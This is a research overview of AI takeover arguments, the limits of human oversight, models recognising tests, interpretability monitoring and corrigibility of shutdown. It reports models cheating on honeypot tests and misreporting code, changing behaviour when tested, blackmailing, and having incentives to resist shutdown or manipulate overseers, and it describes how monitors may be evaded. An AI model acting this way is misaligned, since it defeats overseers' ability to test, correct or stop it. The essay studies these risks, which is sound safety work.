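- **Side effects.** Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that its heat and waste made Earth uninhabitable within months.

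MIRI imagines a superintelligent agent as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. They would do nearly two hundred years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow the agent down, but expects it to plan carefully and use simulations, as designers of space probes do because real tests are expensive. It might also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, since experiments on small things run faster.

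One reason for optimism is the economic law of comparative advantage, which implies that even an agent that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one, just as people didn't keep trading with horses after they had cars.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes recent cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking companies seriously. But he thinks it unlikely that they are leading towards rogue AIs overthrowing governments by military force, because seizing that kind of power is much harder than many people suggest. His argument is strong when applied to an agent like the one in the second stage of the drug example, but weaker when applied to the superintelligence MIRI imagines, which could develop weapons and strategies that governments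 have never faced.

The premise about goals is more open to challenge. MIRI compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Carlsmith recalls Ben Garfinkel's reply to such arguments, that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. Whether the premise holds depends on how well developers can select among possible goals, and the evidence on that is mixed. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, giving an AI exactly the right values may be unnecessary.

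The claim that disempowerment would lead to extinction needs further support. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, calls extinction the classic version of the problem but treats disempowerment as the central issue. An AI that cared even slightly about people might keep them alive if doing so took few of its resources, and Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But keeping people alive would take a much larger share of its resources and carry more risk early on, while all its machinery was still on Earth and people could still threaten it. A small amount of care might then be too little, for the same reason that the drug agent's penalty was.

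MIRI's figure of more than 90% therefore seems too high, since it requires both very poor control over goals and near-total indifference to people. Whatever the exact figure, developers also face a testing problem. They usually make AI systems reliable by letting them fail and fixing them, but they can't safely do that in the situation that matters most, when an AI first has a real opportunity to take control. MIRI compares testing an AI beforehand to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

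## Can people still judge and test an AI more capable than they are?

Developers rely on human judgement to train and test models. In training, people rate the model's answers, or write the tests and instructions that another program uses to rate them. Before release, people look at how the model behaved in tests and decide whether it is safe. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem because of this reliance on human judgement.

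People judging a model more capable than they are may approve work that only looks right. The model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, and there may be no safe test that resembles the first situation in which it has real power.

### Work that people can't check

Suppose a model can't solve a hard engineering problem. If it admits this and hands over a partial design, the reviewer gives it 0.3 out of 1. If it hands over a complete design with a hidden flaw, it gets 1 when the reviewer misses the flaw and 0 when the reviewer finds it. When the reviewer finds 95% of such flaws, the flawed design averages 0.05, so training favours the honest answer. But if the reviewer finds fewer than 70%, the flawed design averages more than 0.3 and training favours it instead. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever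 behaviour earned approval.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger describes the difficulty as a lack of ground truth. If a person can read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong, developers can fix the problem and check again. With a system smarter than its reviewers, the actions may be too complex to follow or the problems too subtle to catch. In November 2025 Hubinger didn't think this had happened yet. Reviewers wanted another model's help with some records, but only because the records were long. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman.

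In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person reading one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish the longer version.

The proof is in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check that every step follows from the ones before. People need to trust the checker and understand what the theorem states, but they don't need to read the proof. This is the best example of work that is far easier to check than to produce, and it lets people accept results they could never have reached themselves.

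The same approach can work for software, where a formal proof can show that a program meets a written specification. Research listed by Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* finds that language models are making such proofs feasible at a much larger scale. But somebody still has to write the specification. In the earlier drug-discovery example, proving that the agent's code computed the score correctly would not have helped, because the score left out long-term side effects. Nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that a business plan or a new law is good for people.

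### Using AI to oversee AI

Researchers hope AI can help people judge work that comes without a formal proof. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, one model might look for flaws in another's work, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. With an adjusted training method, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. In 2024, other researchers extended the idea to image models and analysed it mathematically. The result is encouraging because it suggests that a strong model can use imperfect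 labels to draw on what it already knows. But a strong model may also learn to predict its supervisors' mistakes. If people consistently approve a certain kind of flawed answer, a model that predicts their approval will fit their labels better than one that answers correctly.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it.

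For general capability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game, then measured how those ratings rose with general capability. From this, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer in general capability.

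| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. As the gap widens further, success in Debate levels off at around 50%, while in the other games it generally keeps falling.

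The trends within each game are more encouraging. In Debate, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Mafia, extra capability helped the villagers more than the killer. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

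The figures in the table already assume that developers can oversee in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game favours overseers enough to offset a gap of 400 points:

| Stages | Success at each stage | Success of the whole chain |
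|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. If the game didn't favour overseers at all, a chain wouldn't help, because one stage would succeed about 1% of the time and two stages slightly less often. A great deal therefore depends on whether developers can find forms of oversight in which the overseer has a natural advantage, as a proof checker does.

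Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI carries a 10% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven generations. That takes three and a half years if a new generation arrives every six months, but seven months if one arrives every month. Faster self-improvement would therefore be dangerous even if oversight worked equally well each time.

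The percentages are poor forecasts. The researchers told the models to play the villain, the games were simple, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. They simulated single stages of oversight, then calculated the results for chains of stages by assuming that a failure at one stage doesn't affect the next. The Debate game also left out the possibility that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. But the study does show that some forms of oversight get better as models improve and others get worse, so developers can't assume that better AI reviewers will always keep up with better AI.

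### Models that recognise tests

Even a competent judge can learn little from a test if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Behaving this way requires situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in.

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal. If a model with such a goal would fail their tests 90% of the time, and a safe one would always pass, a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. If the dangerous model recognises nearly all the tests and fails only 5% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19%. The developers can't tell from the pass alone which case they are in.

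Models often recognise tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that the testing company Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being in a test more often than any model it had examined before, and named Apollo in its reasoning. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo had earlier cited test awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers who looked at the internal activity of one of Anthropic's Mythos models found that it was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

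Evidence on how much this changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled safety-relevant moments in tests and in real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Models that behave better when they think they are being tested would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

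Hsu and Arnesen think the gap may come from what a model believes the test is measuring. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect at work. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrong. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

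Another 2026 experiment found the pattern that people worry about, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

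These two results may be compatible. The added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single change to the prompt, chosen because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. Still, Fable 5.2 had cheated on almost none of the other honeypots but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have been too optimistic. The model also sometimes misreported what its code did, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for errors.

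Developers can respond by making tests more like real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) suggest drawing on real conversations because models can recognise hand-written prompts as tests. Developers can also interfere with this recognition. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes how researchers did so in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier, by identifying a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with thinking it was in a test and subtracting it. The approach described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditors who actively look for misbehaviour.

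### The first use that matters

Developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control, a problem that MIRI raised and that more realistic tests don't solve. A capable model may notice that a staged opportunity is fake, and records of real use don't include such opportunities. Hubinger expects models to eventually detect even tests built from real usage data, because past data differs systematically from what a model encounters later.

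Gradual release helps catch some failures. A company could let an AI manage \$10,000, then \$100,000, then \$1 million, and see how it handles each increase. If the AI makes worse choices only because more power puts it in unfamiliar situations, some of those choices should show up while the sums are still small. But this wouldn't expose an AI that was deliberately waiting for more power before misbehaving. Such an AI would behave well with \$1 million in order to get \$10 million, so its record could look just as good as a safe AI's.

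Hubinger's post is a careful attempt to explain why someone who is happy with current models might still worry about this. He thinks so well of Claude 3 Opus that he would probably trust its values, after long and well-informed reflection, over those of a median human. But he argues that most of the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard haven't yet applied. He had listed three possible causes of misalignment in early 2024, and went back to them in November 2025:

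| Possible cause | Chance of a catastrophic problem (2024 estimate) | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model can play | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates agents that seek power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because there had been little training of this kind |

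On the second cause, Hubinger argues that the characters models play will change as the models improve. A weak model can't convincingly play a superintelligence, so training favours simpler characters, such as the scheming AIs of science fiction, which reveal themselves by blackmailing people and explaining why. A stronger model could play a superintelligence based on its own prediction of how one would behave, and a misaligned character of that kind would be much harder to detect.

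The third cause worries him most. A company might train an AI to run businesses over many months because that is worth a lot of money. Such work rewards gathering resources and influence, and doing it well requires steadily pursuing long-term goals. An agent that acquired its own long-term goals this way could keep them by behaving well in training, as described earlier.

This reasoning is coherent, but each step could fail. A commenter on the post objected that current models do provide evidence about the hard part, because the methods that produced them have shown that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation. The commenter also thought that reinforcement learning selects for power-seeking too weakly to overcome the mostly benign character that models start with. This objection is a fair reason to lower the 20–25% figure, but its strength depends on how much reinforcement learning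 companies do, and they have a commercial incentive to do more of it to train agents on long tasks.

If reviewers can't tell whether a model is aligned, Hubinger thinks developers will have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they must trust a training method before they can check its result. He would get most of the evidence for trusting a method from "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way. Because the researchers know what is wrong, they can see whether a method finds or fixes it.

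An OpenAI researcher takes a much more pessimistic view in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published in September 2026. The researcher was an early developer of Lean and later helped pioneer the training of language models to reason in writing. The statement argues that training gives models unintended goals, that they often go to extremes to reach them, and that being able to overpower humanity would give them new ways to do so. In the researcher's view, future tests will tell us almost nothing about whether models would use that ability, because they will know when people are watching or could still stop them. Alignment scores will rise, as scores on every other benchmark have, and models will argue eloquently that people should trust them. The researcher suspects that AI may already be as capable as it can get before good test results stop being trustworthy.

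"Almost nothing" seems too strong. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of attempts after a line told it about the benchmark, and researchers have caught models adjusting to tests without saying so. Tests can also still reveal a real problem when a model misbehaves despite knowing that somebody is watching. But the author is right that good results are less informative than bad ones. A clean record from a model that recognises tests is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could stop it, and asking a better model for help doesn't remove the difficulty. The statement also warns that models may already be close to biasing the advice they give about alignment.

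### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. If researchers could read a model's goals directly, they wouldn't have to infer them from behaviour. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but that it isn't clear it gets better at not thinking about the test while it does so. Reading a model's thoughts therefore may not get harder as models improve, although judging their behaviour probably will.

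Ordinary monitoring relies heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming weaker evidence. Lindsey, in the December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

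Anthropic's team once aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Turning a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses an autoencoder, a system that learns to compress data and then rebuild the original from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is ordinary language, so people can read it. The system learns without being given correct explanations, which is useful because nobody has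 them. Their absence also makes the system's explanations hard to check, since a text might contain enough information to rebuild the activity and still mislead a reader about what it means.

Anthropic already builds monitors for models in everyday use on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents afterwards, often to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time. But according to Lindsey, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They can give investigators a lead or raise an alarm when other methods would have missed the problem, but the absence of an alarm isn't good evidence that a model has no dangerous goal.

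Developers will also be tempted to train models until the monitors stop raising alarms. The monitor would then become another proxy, which a model could satisfy either by dropping the bad thoughts or by having them in a form the monitor can't read. Researchers can use Hubinger's model organisms to tell the difference, because they know which goal they trained into the model and can check whether a tool still finds it after such training. A tool that passes this test might still miss a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable model.

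## Can a capable agent be kept willing to be corrected or shut down?

Developers who can't tell whether an agent has the right goal could still recover from many mistakes if the agent let them correct it, provided they notice the mistakes before the damage is irreversible. Suppose they discover that the drug-discovery agent's score undercounts long-term side effects. They lose some time and money if the agent stops when asked and accepts a new score, but they may be stuck with the flawed score if it resists.

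An agent that cares about outcomes has a reason to resist being corrected or shut down. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Telling the agent that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't help, because it judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. At a minimum, it must:

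- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are broken;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and colleagues then studied the smaller problem of designing a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but give it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should also build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The researchers knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

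### Why a reward for shutting down isn't enough

An obvious approach is to let the agent pursue its normal goal while it runs and give it a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this can give the agent an incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 to it and there is a 50% chance of a press. By misleading its programmers, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

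| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 2, the agent tries to stay on. With a reward of 15, it tries to get itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

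Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 works in this example. But the range narrows as manipulation gets easier, and if manipulation takes no effort or resources, only a reward of exactly 10 removes the incentive to manipulate. A more capable agent can probably manipulate people more easily, so its reward must be set more precisely. The right reward also changes over time. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects its work to be worth 20, a reward of 10 is far too low.

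Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" deals with this by adjusting the reward so that it always equals what the agent expects to get if nobody presses the button. The agent then won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press. But it also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would shut it down.

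Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because the agent could look for a kind of influence that nobody had penalised. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to keep its off-switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

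Suppose a robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the human to decide, and the human judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot benefits from a working off-switch because the human's decision gives it information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

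Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

Once the robot is more than about 94.7% confident, it does better to bypass the human. If the human errs only one time in a hundred, the threshold is about 99.5%. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as its knowledge outgrows the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An AI that knew far more than its operators might likewise conclude that they shouldn't be able to switch it off.

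In the model, a robot that really does know better *should* go ahead, since stopping it would only hurt the human. But people most need an off-switch when an AI is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is certain about the part of its goal that is wrong.

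Designers could also keep the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

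Better-informed operators wouldn't necessarily make an AI more willing to be shut down. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each know things the other doesn't, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the AI wait for the human's decision more often or less often.

A good goal doesn't remove the incentive to avoid correction. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI devoted to human welfare would still gain from making people less likely to overrule it, if it regarded its goal as settled and didn't expect them to catch its mistakes. It could do this without harming anyone, by steering the few people able to overrule it.

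### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility.

The first links preferences to actions. An agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press, whichever it prefers. Most of the assumptions are modest, such as that the agent has transitive preferences and thinks at least one step ahead. The most questionable is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

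The second suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts for a given length of run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can be indifferent in at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. In the other 30 or more pairs, it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

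The third concerns patience. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices to control the button. Suppose an agent would forgo discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If it expects someone to shut it down tonight, it would make the same sacrifice to prevent that. Developers could build impatient agents, but these would be less useful for long projects.

Training the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would break an assumption of the first theorem, but Thornley doubts that developers could rely on such training. An agent trained not to block the button could still use misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent for help. Training against each of these might only teach it to avoid those particular methods, leaving it willing to try others. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak when the agent saw an unusually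 large opportunity. The advice training that nearly eliminated Claude's blackmail suggests that general aversions may be easier to instil than Thornley feared, but it doesn't show how strong they are.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley proposes to solve this by giving up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, and its length is the time until shutdown. Between trajectories of different lengths, the agent has a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Improving either trajectory, by however much, doesn't make the agent prefer it.

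In one of Thornley's examples, the agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one paperclip instead of none, and if shutdown comes late, allowing it gives three instead of two. So the agent allows shutdown, even though nobody has corrected its goal. The argument applies widely because resisting nearly always takes time or computing power that the agent could have used to make paperclips.

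Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, but this doesn't mean the agent would resist half the time. It chooses at random only when the options are certain to lead to different lengths. In the real world, every option leaves some chance of every length, so the agent can compare them as in the table.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains agents this way with a reward function that lowers the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to vary the length at random. This has worked in simple agents, but that is far from showing that it would work in an agent that understands why its developers are training it.

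The proposal can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work and earn \$1 today, or steal \$2. If it is still running tomorrow, it will earn another \$100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals, so working earns about \$100 on average and stealing about \$3. Yet the agent steals, because stealing pays \$1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. Developers would have to get its attitude to shutdown right the first time, but could make as many attempts as they liked at the rest of its goal. This helps if the agent's mistakes are like stealing \$2, but not if its first reckless act is to release a dangerous virus.

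The agent might also build a machine in advance that would resist shutdown if good news arrived. Thornley accepts that this could happen but expects it to be rare, because building such a machine takes resources and the agent must commit itself before the news arrives.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that Thornley's proposal makes agents much less useful. In one small grid, an agent has time to collect only one coin unless it presses a button that extends the game, which gives it time to reach a second. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only some of the time, and this would be true even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay tax because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail.

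This does limit the agent, but less than the example suggests. Thornley shows that, with an extra condition on how the agent weighs different lengths of time before shutdown, it can still invest now for a larger return later. It can also avoid traffic, because being hit by a car isn't the same as receiving a shutdown signal. But it won't make sacrifices to keep its users from wanting to shut it down, which is a serious drawback in an assistant that people want to keep using.

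### Putting obedience before the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps the agent's preferences complete but gives it several goals in a fixed order of importance. Nayebi first proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive nothing afterwards, or tamper with its reward to get more than it could any other way. These environments also contain catastrophic states that the agent's reward wrongly counts as good.

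Nayebi's agent has five goals, the most important first:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do its task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. In a simplified example, waiting for approval earns 100 points, acting without it loses 100, and the task is always worth between −10 and 10. Disobeying lowers the agent's score by 200 points compared with waiting, and doing better at the task can add back at most 20. The drug-discovery agent's penalty for taking control stopped working once the agent's possible score grew large enough. That can't happen here because the task's value has a fixed limit.

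If the agent learns the five goals slightly wrong, the guarantee weakens gradually, because the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the error. But for a single decision, the proof holds only if the error is small in *every* possible situation. The faulty proxies described earlier didn't meet that condition, and a learned measure of "large or irreversible effects" might not either. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is to collect good enough data and get the learned goals to generalise.

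An obedient agent isn't necessarily beneficial. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that they switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, given what they know, and that they can do so without causing harm on average. If people can't judge the agent's work, they may approve something harmful, even if the agent always waits for approval.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI learns a person's preferences from their messages and tries to satisfy them. It combines the robot's uncertainty in the off-switch game with the incomplete preferences that Thornley favours. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), would make shutdown the AI's final goal. An AI that escaped human control and reached its own off-button would press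 it, so its growing abilities would trigger a shutdown instead of a disaster. This turns one of the failures in the first table into a safety feature. An AI that can't reach the button would still have a reason to manipulate people into pressing it, a danger that Soares and colleagues raised, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this isn't so serious.

### Does any of this show that shutdown is catastrophically hard?

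Thorstad argues that the usefulness of survival for many goals doesn't establish an existential risk. An AI that sometimes ignores an off-switch is a nuisance, but the case for existential risk needs the stronger claim that it is hard to build a competent AI that will shut down when people ask it to and its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would also badly set back many of the goals that make survival useful. Thorstad also finds the experiments in which language models resisted shutdown too limited to establish the stronger claim.

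The objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it describes what an agent wants before anyone has made a request, and a request could change the agent's choice. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the revolting things it finds on walks, but when Thorstad tells it to drop one, its preference changes and it does. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care about obeying the request for its own sake.

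Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. At first it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so carrying on is worth about 9. An urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, which lowers the value of carrying on to about −40. The agent therefore shuts down without needing to be trained to obey shutdown requests.

This works because the agent cares what happens to people. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, the same request is mainly evidence that someone is about to interfere. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment is far from such indifference, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner is far from eating them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe directly from the theorem, because the theorem doesn't show how much future AIs will care about people. The evidence on alignment training gives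 some reason to expect that they will care to some extent.

Besides caring, the agent must also believe that the people asking may know something it doesn't. If it has already considered their worry and thinks it mistaken, it may hardly change its estimate, as in the off-switch game when the robot is nearly certain. Thorstad's reply also works best when people know that a catastrophe is coming and warn the agent emphatically. With a very capable system, they might have only a vague suspicion about a plan they can't follow.

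Thorstad has shown that the theorems by themselves don't make catastrophic resistance likely. Developers who rely on an off-switch still need good evidence that the switch will work on the system they are about to release.

### Would corrigibility survive self-modification?

An agent may accept correction today and still build a successor that doesn't. Utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's reward to compensate it in full for being shut down, is bad at preventing this. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent with this adjustment writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Making the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do even that much, because the adjustment makes up for anything it would lose in an unsafe shutdown. For the same reason, when rewriting its own code, it would drop its ability to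 shut down safely if keeping it took any extra work.

An agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources checking repeatedly that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane immediately could hurt someone, and dismantling the site might require part of the agent to keep running for days.

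Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard: the AI should *want* the switch to keep existing and working even when it could rewrite itself. Everitt's realistic agent suggests why this preference might last. If such an agent values accepting correction, it has a reason to build that value into its successors. However, if its designers defined correction badly, it has the same reason to preserve the bad definition.

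Thornley is fairly optimistic about agents that don't care how long they run. The easiest way for such an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would have the same attitude to shutdown. Making a capable agent with a different attitude would probably require a training process, which is expensive and gives people a chance to notice. This argument is less reassuring about self-improvement, where the agent is trying to build something different from itself and its developers may have asked for the training.

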